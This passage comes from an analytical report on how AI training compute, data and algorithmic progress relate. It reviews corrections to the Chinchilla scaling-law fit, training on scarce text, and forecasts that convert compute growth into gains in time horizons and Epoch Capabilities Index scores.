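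Two models with nearly the same training compute illustrate the formula. The values below for the two kinds of loss come from a later, corrected fit, in which E is 1.82, A is 482, B is 2,085, α is 0.348 and β is 0.366.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.000 |
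| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.082 | 0.075 | 1.974 |

Gopher was trained on far too little text for its number of parameters. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, an exam-style test covering 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60 percent. Chinchilla did better in 51 of the subjects. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that this is a single comparison at large scale and that they did not test intermediate scales.

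Under the corrected fit, a developer who kept Gopher's ratio of about one token per parameter would need only about twice Chinchilla's compute to reach Chinchilla's predicted loss, even though that ratio is too low by a factor of nearly 20.

With equal exponents, the two terms that shrink have the same form as the CES function from growth theory, with parameters and tokens as the inputs. An exponent of about 0.36 corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.74. Because this is below 1, a shortage of either input limits how far the loss can fall. Even with unlimited parameters, a model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens could not get below a loss of 1.89. Increasing both inputs to about 8 times Chinchilla's levels would reach that loss, but would take roughly 60 times the compute.

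Returns diminish even when compute is spent in the best proportions. Each tenfold increase in compute then removes about a third of the loss that remains above the floor. Planners set targets in time horizons or ECI points, not in loss, so they need other evidence to know what budget a target requires.

### Why two laboratories measured different coefficients

Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had found that the best number of tokens grows as compute to the power 0.27, and model size as compute to the power 0.73. By their rule, a hundredfold increase in compute needs about 3.5 times as much data, compared with 10 times as much by Hoffmann's. The gap widens when a forecast covers a larger increase in compute. For a ten-thousandfold increase, Kaplan's rule gives 12 times as much data and Hoffmann's gives 100 times.

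Developers put most of their extra compute into larger models and kept the amount of text almost constant. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Megatron-Turing NLG, with 530 billion parameters, trained on 270 billion tokens, about half a token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that a model of GPT-3's size should train on 3.7 trillion tokens, about 12 times as many as GPT-3 did.

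Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference partly to the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally raise it during a short warmup and then lower it gradually until training ends. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, for all their models, and took the results for shorter training from partway through. A model halfway through a long schedule still has a high learning rate, so it performs worse than one whose schedule ends there. Hoffmann and colleagues matched the schedule to the length of each run. They also used larger models, mostly above 500 million parameters, whereas many of Kaplan's had fewer than 100 million.

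Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested this explanation with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They first reproduced the exponent of 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured before correcting for batch size (the number of tokens processed in each training step), then changed one part of the method at a time. The table gives their results on one of two datasets, along with the data requirement each exponent implies.

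| Method | Exponent for model size | Data needed for 100 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction of Kaplan's method | 0.84 | 2.1× |
| Operations in the model's last layer included | 0.71 | 3.9× |
| Shorter warmup for smaller models | 0.60 | 6.3× |
| Learning rate lowered over the length of each run | 0.57 | 7.2× |
| Settings tuned for each model size, with a constant learning rate after warmup | 0.50 | 10× |

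Counting all the operations, shortening the warmup and tuning each model properly were the changes that mattered. Matching the schedule to each run, which Hoffmann and colleagues had emphasised, made little difference, and the final row reaches their exponent without it. The three changes corrected faults that were all worst in small models. Leaving the last layer out of the count, for example, omitted about 10 percent of the operations in the larger models and about 90 percent in the smallest. Kaplan's long warmup made small models need more text than they otherwise would have, so data requirements seemed to rise slowly with scale.

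Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. They assumed the Chinchilla formula was true and used it to generate results for 20 models in Kaplan's range of sizes. Like Kaplan, they left the parameters that store the vocabulary out of their parameter counts. The simulated models gave an exponent close to 0.73. So a forecaster could measure Kaplan's exponent quite accurately in small models and still go wrong by applying it to large ones.

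### What later checks found

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent for data in three ways, which gave 0.50, 0.51 and 0.54. The last estimate came from fitting the loss formula directly. That fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, which did not match how they had trained Chinchilla. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the original data points from a published chart and fitted the formula again. Their fit implied about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods.

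The cause was that the fitting program was set to average the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made it stop before it had found the best values. One of Chinchilla's lead authors later confirmed this. For a planner with a budget of 10^26 FLOP, the original values imply about 39 trillion tokens and the corrected ones about 16 trillion.

The same fault made the exponent look far more certain than it was. Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval for it only 0.001 wide. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have taken about 600,000 training runs. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check with a different method of reading the chart and got an interval about 0.045 wide, around an exponent still close to 0.50. An uncertainty of that size matters little when extrapolating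 over a small range of compute. For a hundredfold increase in compute, a difference of 0.05 in the exponent changes the data needed by about a quarter.

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the parameter counts in the Chinchilla paper differed from those implied by the described model designs by up to 15.2 percent. With other counts, the best ratio still stayed near 20 tokens per parameter, falling by only 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute. They then deliberately introduced errors into the counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the ratio but kept it constant across scales. Adding a fixed number to every count made the ratio rise or fall with compute, because the addition is large relative to a small model and negligible for a big one. Leaving out the vocabulary parameters,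 as Kaplan did, causes this second kind of error.

Developers commonly choose a model's size by training models of several sizes with the same compute, fitting a parabola to their losses, and taking its lowest point as the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this method gives a biased answer even on perfect data. From published results for Meta's Llama 3, the paper estimates that the bias wastes 6.5 percent of a training budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or about 1.4 million dollars' worth of compute. The formula itself may also be improvable. *Skaling* (2026) proposes a different one, which on one large collection of runs cut the prediction error by about two thirds for models larger than those in the fit. However, the two formulas did about equally well on that collection when both model size and data went far beyond the fit.

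These corrections are modest. Experiments support increasing parameters and data at about the same rate when the model trains on each piece of text only once and the developer wants the lowest loss from a fixed training budget, though few developers are in exactly that position.

### Why developers train small models for longer

The rule of 20 considers only the compute used in training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses this limitation and lists how far well-known models have departed from the rule.

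| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |
| Llama 1 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 143 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 |

A developer trains a model once but runs inference every time someone uses it, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) explains that a developer who expects heavy use can train a smaller model on more text than is optimal under the scaling law, so that running it takes less compute.

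The corrected Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of the trade-off between compute for training and compute for running a model, although it was fitted to models trained on different text from Meta's. It predicts the same loss for a model with Llama 3 8B's size and data as for a model of about 34 billion parameters trained on 0.65 trillion tokens. The smaller model takes about 5.5 times as much compute to train and 23 times as much text, but uses less than a quarter as much compute per token to run. Its total compute for training and use is lower once users have put more than about 11 trillion tokens through it.

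The data requirement therefore depends on a forecast of how much people will use the model. A budget of 10^26 FLOP would require about 4 trillion tokens at one token per parameter, 18 trillion at the Chinchilla ratio and 177 trillion at Llama 3 8B's ratio. For the same reason, anyone comparing released models by training compute has to allow for how long each one was trained.

The best ratio also depends on the quality of the text. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues, who found that higher-quality data lowers the best number of tokens per parameter. But filtering for quality leaves less text to train on. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) describes earlier work that compared repeating a small, filtered dataset with using fresh text of lower quality, and found that the benefit of filtering depends on the compute budget. A small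 training run may not use up the filtered text, but a large one has to repeat it many times.

### Training when text is scarce

Until recently, developers could treat text as free and unlimited. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the compute spent on pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from general text, grows fourfold a year, while the amount of text on the web grows by 3 percent. If the number of tokens per parameter stays constant, the amount of text needed then doubles every year.

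A 2024 study by Villalobos and colleagues projected that in 2026 training datasets would become as large as the whole stock of public text written by people, according to *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (Baron, Berman and colleagues, 2026). The date does not depend much on the exact size of the stock. If the need for text doubles each year, a stock four times larger would last only about two years longer.

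Developers' simplest response is to use the same text more than once. Muennighoff and colleagues proposed a formula for the value of repetition in 2023, which Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*:

effective tokens = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R ÷ R*)))

U is the number of different tokens, R is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R* is a constant that experimenters estimate. If R* is 15, say, 4 passes through a text are equivalent to one pass through 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes are equivalent to one pass through 10.5 times as much. The multiple never exceeds 16, however many passes are made.

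In this formula an extra pass always helps a little, but in practice a model that sees the same text too often begins to memorise it and gets worse at predicting anything else. This is called overfitting. Lovelace and colleagues trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters on datasets of 50 million to 6 billion tokens, making up to 16 passes through the data. They found that each additional pass did more damage than the one before, and that the damage was greatest in large models. The simplest version of their formula adds a penalty proportional to R × N ÷ U to the Chinchilla loss.

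The penalty changes how a developer should spend a budget. Lovelace and colleagues tested this with 500 million tokens and 2 × 10^19 FLOP. The Chinchilla formula, which treats repeated text as new, gave a model of 700 million parameters trained for 10 passes. Their own formula gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. The larger model did better, with a perplexity of 17.7 compared with 20.4. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between.) Muennighoff and colleagues had instead advised smaller models and more passes, which Lovelace and colleagues trace to a choice of method in the earlier analysis.

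Kim and colleagues asked how good a model could get if text were fixed and compute unlimited. They used 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual settings, adding either passes over the data or parameters eventually made the models worse. They then tuned weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and so discourages memorising. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the standard one, and with this tuning, models kept improving as they got larger. They also tried ensembling, which means training several models separately and averaging their predictions.

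They measured the saving in data by calculating how much more text the usual method would need to match each result. A single model with 1.4 billion parameters and tuned weight decay matched the usual method trained on 2.1 times as much text. An ensemble of five such models matched it at 3.75 times as much. Their headline figure of 5.17 times is an extrapolation to infinitely many, infinitely large models.

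Replacing text in this way takes a lot of compute. If each of the five models made 16 passes over the data, as the described settings suggest, the ensemble took about 1.3 × 10^20 FLOP to train. That is roughly 10,000 times the 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP or so that a developer with 200 million tokens would use under the rule of 20.

The same experiments show that compute can be used to generate useful training text. Kim and colleagues had an ensemble of eight models generate text, mixed it with the original 200 million tokens, and trained a new model of 300 million parameters on the mixture. It reached a loss of 3.36, compared with 3.57 for the best model of that size trained on the original text alone. It kept 83 percent of the ensemble's advantage and needed one eighth of the compute to run. Even when a single model generated the text, a new model of the same size trained with it performed better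 than the model that generated it. Earlier researchers had found that models trained on machine-generated text can deteriorate. Kim and colleagues avoided this by keeping the real text in the mixture.

They also continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on mathematical text, which is closer to commercial practice. An ensemble of eight models trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 percent on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2 percent for a single model trained on all 73 billion. The comparison favours the ensemble because the single model used an earlier team's settings. Reducing the batch size alone had raised the score on 4 billion tokens from 30.6 to 34.5 percent.

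Differences in training settings explain part of the disagreement in this literature. In October 2026 Baron and colleagues reported experiments with 25 million to 400 million tokens and models of up to 398 million parameters. They first used a method based on Lovelace's, which keeps weight decay the same at every scale. On 100 million tokens, the loss reached a minimum of 3.35 at 10^19 FLOP and rose with more compute, so a planner using this method would have assigned a negative value to compute beyond that point. They then fitted rules for adjusting weight decay and the learning rate to the size of the model, the amount of text and the number of passes, and allowed for ensembles. With these changes, the loss fell to 3.27 at 10^19 FLOP and to just under 3.20 at 10^20. The better settings alone lowered the loss, but it still began to rise again with enough compute, and it kept falling only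 when ensembles were used.

Baron and colleagues also estimate that a developer should start training ensembles once its compute budget exceeds about 14,000 × U^1.9 FLOP. For 100 million tokens, the threshold is 2 × 10^19 FLOP. For 15 trillion tokens, it would be about 10^29 FLOP, a thousand times the budget in the example at the start of this section. The second figure is an extrapolation to a dataset tens of thousands of times larger than any they tested, so it can only suggest that ensembles are a remedy for data shortages much more severe than those facing a developer with trillions of tokens.

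Together, the experiments rule out a strict fixed-coefficient model for text and compute, but they do not establish a rate of exchange between the two that planners could use at commercial scale. Economists are also undecided about how much a shortage of text would matter. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes data among the possible bottlenecks in AI progress, but cites an argument by Ho and colleagues (2024) that most algorithmic progress lets developers achieve more with the same data, in which case text need not limit progress.

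### Data that people have to make

Developers mainly pay to collect and filter web text, which already exists. Other training data has to be created. Developers pay experts to write example answers to difficult questions, or to rank the answers that models give. They also buy or build environments for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that led to success. An environment might consist of a faulty program, the tools to repair it, and an automatic test of the repair.

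The cost of data can exceed the cost of compute. Kandpal and Raffel (2025) argue, in the title of a position paper, that *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*. A rough calculation shows why the issue hardly arises as long as developers do not pay for most of the text. The figures that Czech and colleagues give for wasted compute imply a price of about $57 million for 10^26 FLOP. If an expert charges $100 an hour and writes 1,000 tokens in that time, the same money would buy 570 million tokens, about one for every 32,000 that the Chinchilla rule requires. Expert writing can therefore supply only a tiny share of the tokens in a large training run, and a planner has to budget for it separately.

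Tokens per parameter is not a useful measure for reinforcement learning, because the model generates most of the text itself. The developer's main choice is how many times to use each environment. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter and training on it about six, so a model with 100 billion parameters that makes 1,000 attempts at a task, each 50,000 tokens long, would use 4 × 10^19 FLOP. At the same price for compute, that costs about 23 dollars, though the true cost would be higher because chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it. If the environment cost 1,000 dollars to build, the developer would have spent over 40 times as much on data as on compute. With 100,000 attempts, the compute would cost more than twice as much as the environment.

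Developers cannot reuse an environment indefinitely, because a model learns little from a task that it always solves or always fails. How soon a task reaches that point depends on the model, and more capable models need harder tasks, which may take people longer to build. The data cost per unit of progress could therefore change even if the price per environment stayed constant.

Laboratories publish almost no figures that would settle the question. Cunningham and colleagues list the share of research spending that goes to data among the biggest unknowns in their field, and ask companies to disclose it. Most laboratories have not published their scaling laws for reinforcement learning either. Planners have a well-tested ratio of text to compute for a training run, but no comparable ratio for the data that people make.

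## Comparisons of released models: how capability rises with compute

Forecasters estimate how much compute a target in time horizons or index points requires by comparing released models whose scores are public and whose training compute they know or can estimate. In most of these comparisons, each tenfold increase in compute adds a roughly constant amount of capability. That amount varies between comparisons, and the difference can change the estimated compute requirement tenfold.

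### Why the time horizon might grow in proportion to compute

The Whitfill formula multiplies future compute growth by a coefficient of about 1 to predict growth in the time horizon. Whitfill and colleagues derive it from a small model of AI progress. They assume that a model's time horizon depends only on its effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If ε is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to effective compute, then:

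growth of time horizon = ε × (growth of training compute + growth of algorithmic efficiency)

They also assume that experimental compute is what improves algorithms. By Jones's equation, algorithmic efficiency then grows in the long run at λ/β times the growth rate of experimental compute. If training and experiments keep constant shares of R&D compute, both grow as fast as the total, and the equation becomes:

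growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of R&D compute

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon grew at a roughly constant rate, and so did OpenAI's R&D compute. If λ/β was also constant, ε must have been constant too. Whitfill and colleagues conclude that ε will probably stay constant, in which case halving the growth rate of compute would halve the growth rate of the time horizon.

The record of released models cannot by itself show that more compute causes higher capability, because research staff and data grew alongside compute. The causal claim therefore depends on the assumptions of the fixed-ratio model, and the record contains no long slowdown in compute that would test them.

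The assumption that compute is the only input matters little. When Whitfill and colleagues add researchers as a second input, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

### The check on Llama and Qwen

Researchers can also test the forecasting model without waiting for a slowdown. If it is correct, time horizon plotted against training compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line for AI models built with the same algorithms, and the slope should be the same for every family of models.

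Whitfill and colleagues tested how capability rises with compute in Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each come in several sizes built with nearly the same methods. They inferred time horizons from both families' scores on benchmarks other than METR's, and also ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. The resulting 30 data points spanned about four orders of magnitude of compute. The researchers fitted one slope to all the data, with a separate starting level for each combination of family and benchmark. The slope explained 90.6 percent of the variation that remained after accounting for the starting levels.

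The line levelled off for the largest models, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, which gave the small models far more tokens per parameter than the large ones. Whitfill and colleagues therefore replaced each model's training compute with the least compute that could reach the same loss under the Chinchilla formula. With the formula's corrected values, the step from 8 to 70 billion parameters counts as a 27-fold increase in compute instead of a 9-fold one, and the step from 70 to 405 billion as 10-fold instead of 6-fold. After this adjustment, one slope explained 94.9 percent of the variation.

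The adjusted slope, their estimate of ε, is 0.454. At that slope, ten times the effective compute makes the time horizon 2.8 times as long, and doubling the horizon takes about 4.6 times the effective compute.

This is compatible with a coefficient of 1, which also counts the gain from extra experiments. If λ/β is 1.2, doubling R&D compute doubles training compute and raises efficiency 2.3-fold, which together give the required factor of 4.6 (2 × 2.3). Whitfill and colleagues cite a separate estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI, which would make the coefficient 0.89.

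An example using the same numbers shows why the assumption of constant shares matters. Suppose OpenAI added no chips but raised the share of its R&D compute spent on final training runs from about a tenth, as in 2024, to a fifth. Its training compute would double and its experimental compute would fall by 11 percent. Its time horizon would eventually be about 29 percent longer, but the Whitfill formula predicts no growth.

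The check has narrower support than 30 separate models would provide, because its 30 data points count each model once for every benchmark. Neither family consists of reasoning models, which have set the record on most capability measures since late 2024.

### What a slowdown in compute would do

Whitfill and colleagues used their formula to estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay future milestones. They took OpenAI's projection of its compute spending to 2030, assumed that chips would keep getting cheaper at the past rate, and held compute growth after 2030 at its 2029–2030 rate. On this path, compute grows at about its historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that.

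They forecast that the first model with a one-month time horizon at 50 percent success will arrive in 2033, whereas the simple trend reaches that horizon in 2029. At 80 percent success, they forecast a one-month horizon seven years later than the trend does.

More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown begins. Suppose the horizon doubles every seven months until compute growth halves, and every 14 months after that. A milestone three doublings past that point then arrives 21 months late, and one six doublings past it arrives 42 months late. The 80 percent horizon is shorter than the 50 percent horizon, so when the slowdown begins it has more doublings left to reach a given length, and its delay is longer.

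The formula assumes that algorithmic progress slows as soon as growth in experimental compute slows, whereas in Jones's equation it slows gradually. Whitfill and colleagues ignore the delay because compute has been growing so fast that the adjustment takes only months, though they acknowledge that it would take longer in a slowdown.

A larger uncertainty is whether ε falls as models get bigger. Even after the adjustment for tokens per parameter, the Llama and Qwen data curve slightly, so each tenfold increase in compute brings less gain at the top of the range. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a version in which ε declines with scale, and it explained 97.2 percent of the variation. The straight line fits about equally well, but in the declining version the same slowdown delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two.

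The forecast dates also depend on the choice of past trend. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* extends two historical trends to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, without modelling compute. If the horizon keeps doubling every four months, as it had since 2024, models reach one month by the end of 2027. If it doubles every seven months, the average since 2019, they reach it by the end of 2029.

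### Turning the formula round

A planner can use the elasticity to calculate how much compute a given rate of progress requires. Effective compute has to grow 4.6-fold for each doubling of the horizon. Dividing that growth by the efficiency gain from algorithmic progress over the same period gives the growth needed in physical training compute.

Whitfill and colleagues use the same equation to estimate algorithmic progress, dividing the growth of the time horizon by ε and subtracting the growth of training compute. They include the models from outside China that have both METR measurements and compute estimates. They estimate about 3.5-fold progress a year, with a 95 percent interval from roughly 2-fold to 37-fold.

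The next table applies these estimates to several doubling times. Its last column uses the Whitfill formula directly, with a coefficient of 1.

| Doubling time of the horizon | Effective compute, growth per year | Training compute, growth per year at 3.5-fold algorithmic progress | R&D compute, growth per year at a coefficient of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 14× | 4× | 3.3× |
| 4.2 months | 78× | 22× | 7× |
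| 4 months | 97× | 28× | 8× |
| 89 days | 520× | 150× | 17× |

The last column grows more slowly because it uses the Whitfill formula, in which algorithms improve faster when a laboratory runs more experiments. In the column before it, algorithmic progress is fixed at 3.5-fold regardless of how much the laboratory spends.

A seven-month doubling time fits the record of compute growth well. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Whitfill and colleagues calculated the figure of 3.5 by subtracting actual compute growth, so the match is not independent evidence for the formula.

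Recent doubling times do not fit this calculation. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, and in May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave 4.2 months for METR's 80 percent horizon. Training compute would have to grow 150-fold a year to produce the first rate and 22-fold to produce the second. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows only about 3.3-fold a year, so at least one of the calculation's assumptions must have failed.

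Algorithms may have improved faster than 3.5-fold a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year, a four-month doubling time would require about 20-fold algorithmic progress, which is inside Whitfill and colleagues' interval, while an 89-day doubling time would require about 105-fold, which is far outside it. Or the elasticity may be higher than 0.454 for newer models. With fivefold growth in compute and 3.5-fold algorithmic progress, it would have to be about 0.73 for a four-month doubling time and about 1 for 89 days.

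Epoch AI finds that progress on its capabilities index sped up from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024, and that METR's trend accelerated by 40 percent that October. Developers introduced reasoning models and began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning at about the same time, which suggests that these models explain the faster progress. Such gains count as algorithmic progress in the formula, but they may not continue at a steady rate. Developers could increase reinforcement learning very quickly because they started with little of it, but they can't keep doing so once it takes up a large share of their compute.

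Part of the acceleration also comes from a change in the tasks used to measure it. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 percent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. The measured gain between GPT-4 and GPT-5 became 2.4 or 3.6 times as large, depending on the version of GPT-4. At an elasticity of 0.454, the effective compute needed to explain that gain rises 7-fold or 17-fold, even though the models are the same. A forecaster who adopts the new horizons should therefore re-estimate the elasticity on the new tasks. METR notes that the new doubling time is within the margin of error of the old one.

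Other choices in the definition of a time horizon have similar effects. METR averages several people's times on a task with the geometric mean, and calculates that the arithmetic mean would raise those averages by about 25 percent. If every model's horizon rose by a quarter, a one-month target would take about 1.6 times less effective compute to reach. According to *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, requiring an 80 percent success rate instead of 50 percent delays one-month tasks by around a year on the seven-month trend, and a year on that trend takes 14 times the effective compute. METR warns that work where mistakes have serious consequences or are hard to detect may need a success rate of 98 percent or higher before it is useful to give it to an AI system.

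### The same target in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index

Targets on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) need a different slope. Cunningham and colleagues fitted ECI scores against the natural logarithm of training compute for the models in Epoch AI's data and found a slope of about 6.5. A tenfold increase in compute therefore goes with a gain of about 15 points. If that slope describes effective compute, a 10-point gain requires about 4.7 times as much effective compute.

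Because algorithms were improving over the same years, this slope can overstate the effect of compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method behind the ECI, avoids this problem by comparing models within a family. On the paper's original scale, capability rose by 0.18 for each unit of log compute in the first Llama family, 0.20 in Llama 2 and 0.12 in Llama 3.1. On the ECI scale, these slopes are roughly 10, 11 and 7 points per tenfold increase in compute. At the average slope of about 9 points, a 10-point gain takes 12 times the effective compute instead of 4.7 times.

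These slopes are also uncertain. Epoch AI has since estimated the index again with more data, and in Epoch AI's current scores Llama 2 70B is 15.2 points above Llama 2 7B, which has a tenth as many parameters. That agrees with the steeper slope. Llama 3.1 shows the same flattening that Whitfill and colleagues noticed:

| Llama 3.1 models compared | Increase in training compute | ECI gain | Gain per tenfold increase in compute |
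|---|---|---|---|
| 8B to 70B | 8.8× | 10.1 points | 10.8 points |
| 70B to 405B | 5.8× | 3.5 points | 4.6 points |

Adjusting for tokens per parameter lowers the two slopes to about 7 and 3.5 points, so the curve still flattens. But the 90 percent interval for the 8B model alone runs from 104 to 121 points, wide enough that the true relationship could be a straight line. Ho and colleagues could not explain why the slope for Llama 3.1 was so much lower than for the earlier families.

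The growth of the index over time is another test of these slopes. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 17.5-fold. The slope from Cunningham and colleagues then predicts about 19 points a year, and the average slope within the Llama families predicts about 11. The index at the frontier rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 after it. The lower slope's prediction is close to the average of these two rates, but a constant slope can fit both periods only if effective compute began to grow faster.

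Ho and colleagues also provide a way to convert between ECI scores and time horizons. Across the models METR had tested, ECI scores explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, and about 4.5 points corresponded to one doubling. Combining this with the slopes within model families gives an average elasticity of 0.62 for the time horizon. For Llama 3.1 alone it is 0.44, close to Whitfill and colleagues' 0.454, though their estimate partly relies on the same models.

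The table below shows several ways to calculate the compute needed for the target used earlier, an eightfold increase in the time horizon within two years. Every row assumes algorithmic progress of 3.5-fold a year, and the last row also uses Epoch AI's rule of thumb that 5 ECI points correspond to one doubling.

| Source of the slope | Effective compute to double the horizon | Effective compute for an eightfold increase | Training compute needed, relative to today |
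|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues: time horizons within two families | 4.6× | 97× | 8× |
| Ho and colleagues: capability scores within three families | 3.1× | 29× | 2.3× |
| Cunningham and colleagues: ECI across all models | 2.2× | 10× | 0.8× |

The planner either has to buy eight times as much training compute or can manage with slightly less than today's.

The gap is wider for recent rates of progress. The frontier has gained 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, which would require training compute to grow about 2.5-fold a year at the steeper ECI slope. A four-month doubling of the time horizon would require 28-fold growth a year. Compute has actually grown about fivefold a year, which is more than the ECI estimate but far less than the time-horizon estimate.

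### Percentage scores and the spread between models

Some forecasters measure capability with a single benchmark. Epoch AI's *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* reports that above 10^24 FLOP, each tenfold increase in compute adds around 12 percentage points to scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and around 17 to scores on MATH Level 5, a set of competition mathematics problems. Neither rate can continue for long, because scores cannot exceed 100 percent.

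In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) deal with the ceiling on test scores by using the log-odds of a correct answer, which is the logarithm of the share of right answers divided by the share of wrong ones. They studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU test. After allowing for the release period and the developer, a tenfold increase in compute raised the log-odds by 0.79. Because this elasticity of the odds is constant, the compute needed for each extra percentage point depends on the starting score. Going from 50 to 60 percent takes about 3.3 times the compute, while going from 80 to 90 percent takes about 11 times.

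Individual models fall far from this line. Compute explains only 32 percent of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45 percent among the major developers. Even after allowing for release period and developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would need 41 times more compute to match one at the 90th percentile. Some of this spread comes from specialisation, since a model trained to write code may score low on a general test. But a planner who uses the average line to set a compute budget may find that a particular model needs several times more or less.

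Mertens and colleagues find that compute matters much more at the frontier, where it explains 80 to 90 percent of performance. They compared the best model from the start of their period, Llama 2 70B, with the best from the end, GPT-4.5, and estimated that training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold between them. That would mean OpenAI used about 4 × 10^27 FLOP for GPT-4.5, around 100 times as much as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. OpenAI has not published a figure. If the estimate is too high, the analysis overstates compute's contribution. An overestimate would also make GPT-4.5 look inefficient for an OpenAI model, as Mertens and colleagues found.

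The lack of published compute figures affects every slope described so far. Staff at Epoch AI have said that compute data are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones, and Cunningham and colleagues describe the data since 2024 as scarce. For this reason, Epoch AI's trends for GPQA Diamond and MATH Level 5 leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1. Forecasters therefore measure slopes mostly on older models with published parameters and apply them to closed models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, without knowing how much compute those models used.

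### Gaining capability without more pre-training

A developer can also improve a model after pre-training. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3. On the ECI, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters. The version trained to reason at length scores 144.8, and the other scores 139.0.

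Gaining the 6.6 points between V3 and R1 through training compute alone would take 2.8 times as much compute at the steeper ECI slope, or about 5 times as much at the average slope within the Llama families. A forecaster who knew only the compute used for pre-training would see capability rise while that compute stayed the same.

Reasoning models also use more inference compute, because they write long chains of working before they answer. OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of several models that use even more compute on each question. The ECI gap between the Pro and ordinary versions was 0.3 points for GPT-5, 1.8 for GPT-5.2, 2.1 for GPT-5.4 and 3.0 for GPT-5.5. Each gap is small compared with the uncertainty in the scores, but the steady increase suggests newer models may make better use of extra inference compute.

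Epoch AI estimates that, on many tasks, a model trained with a tenth as much compute as another can match it by using roughly ten times as much inference compute, though this rate is quite uncertain. Developers can shift compute towards inference by having a model produce many answers and check them, or by letting it reason for longer. They can shift it towards training by training on more text per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio, or by training a small model on a larger one's answers.

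If training and inference compute trade off one for one, the work a developer gets from its models is proportional to training compute times inference compute. Doubling both gives four times the output, because the developer can run twice as many copies of a model that is twice as productive per unit of inference compute. The trade-off holds only over a few orders of magnitude, beyond which more of one kind of compute cannot make up for less of the other.

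Cunningham and colleagues express a similar trade-off in ECI points. Using an earlier Epoch AI study, they calculate that a one-point gain is equivalent to a 16 to 35 percent increase in the inference compute used for AI research work. They caution that the estimate is out of date and combines studies with different tasks and models.

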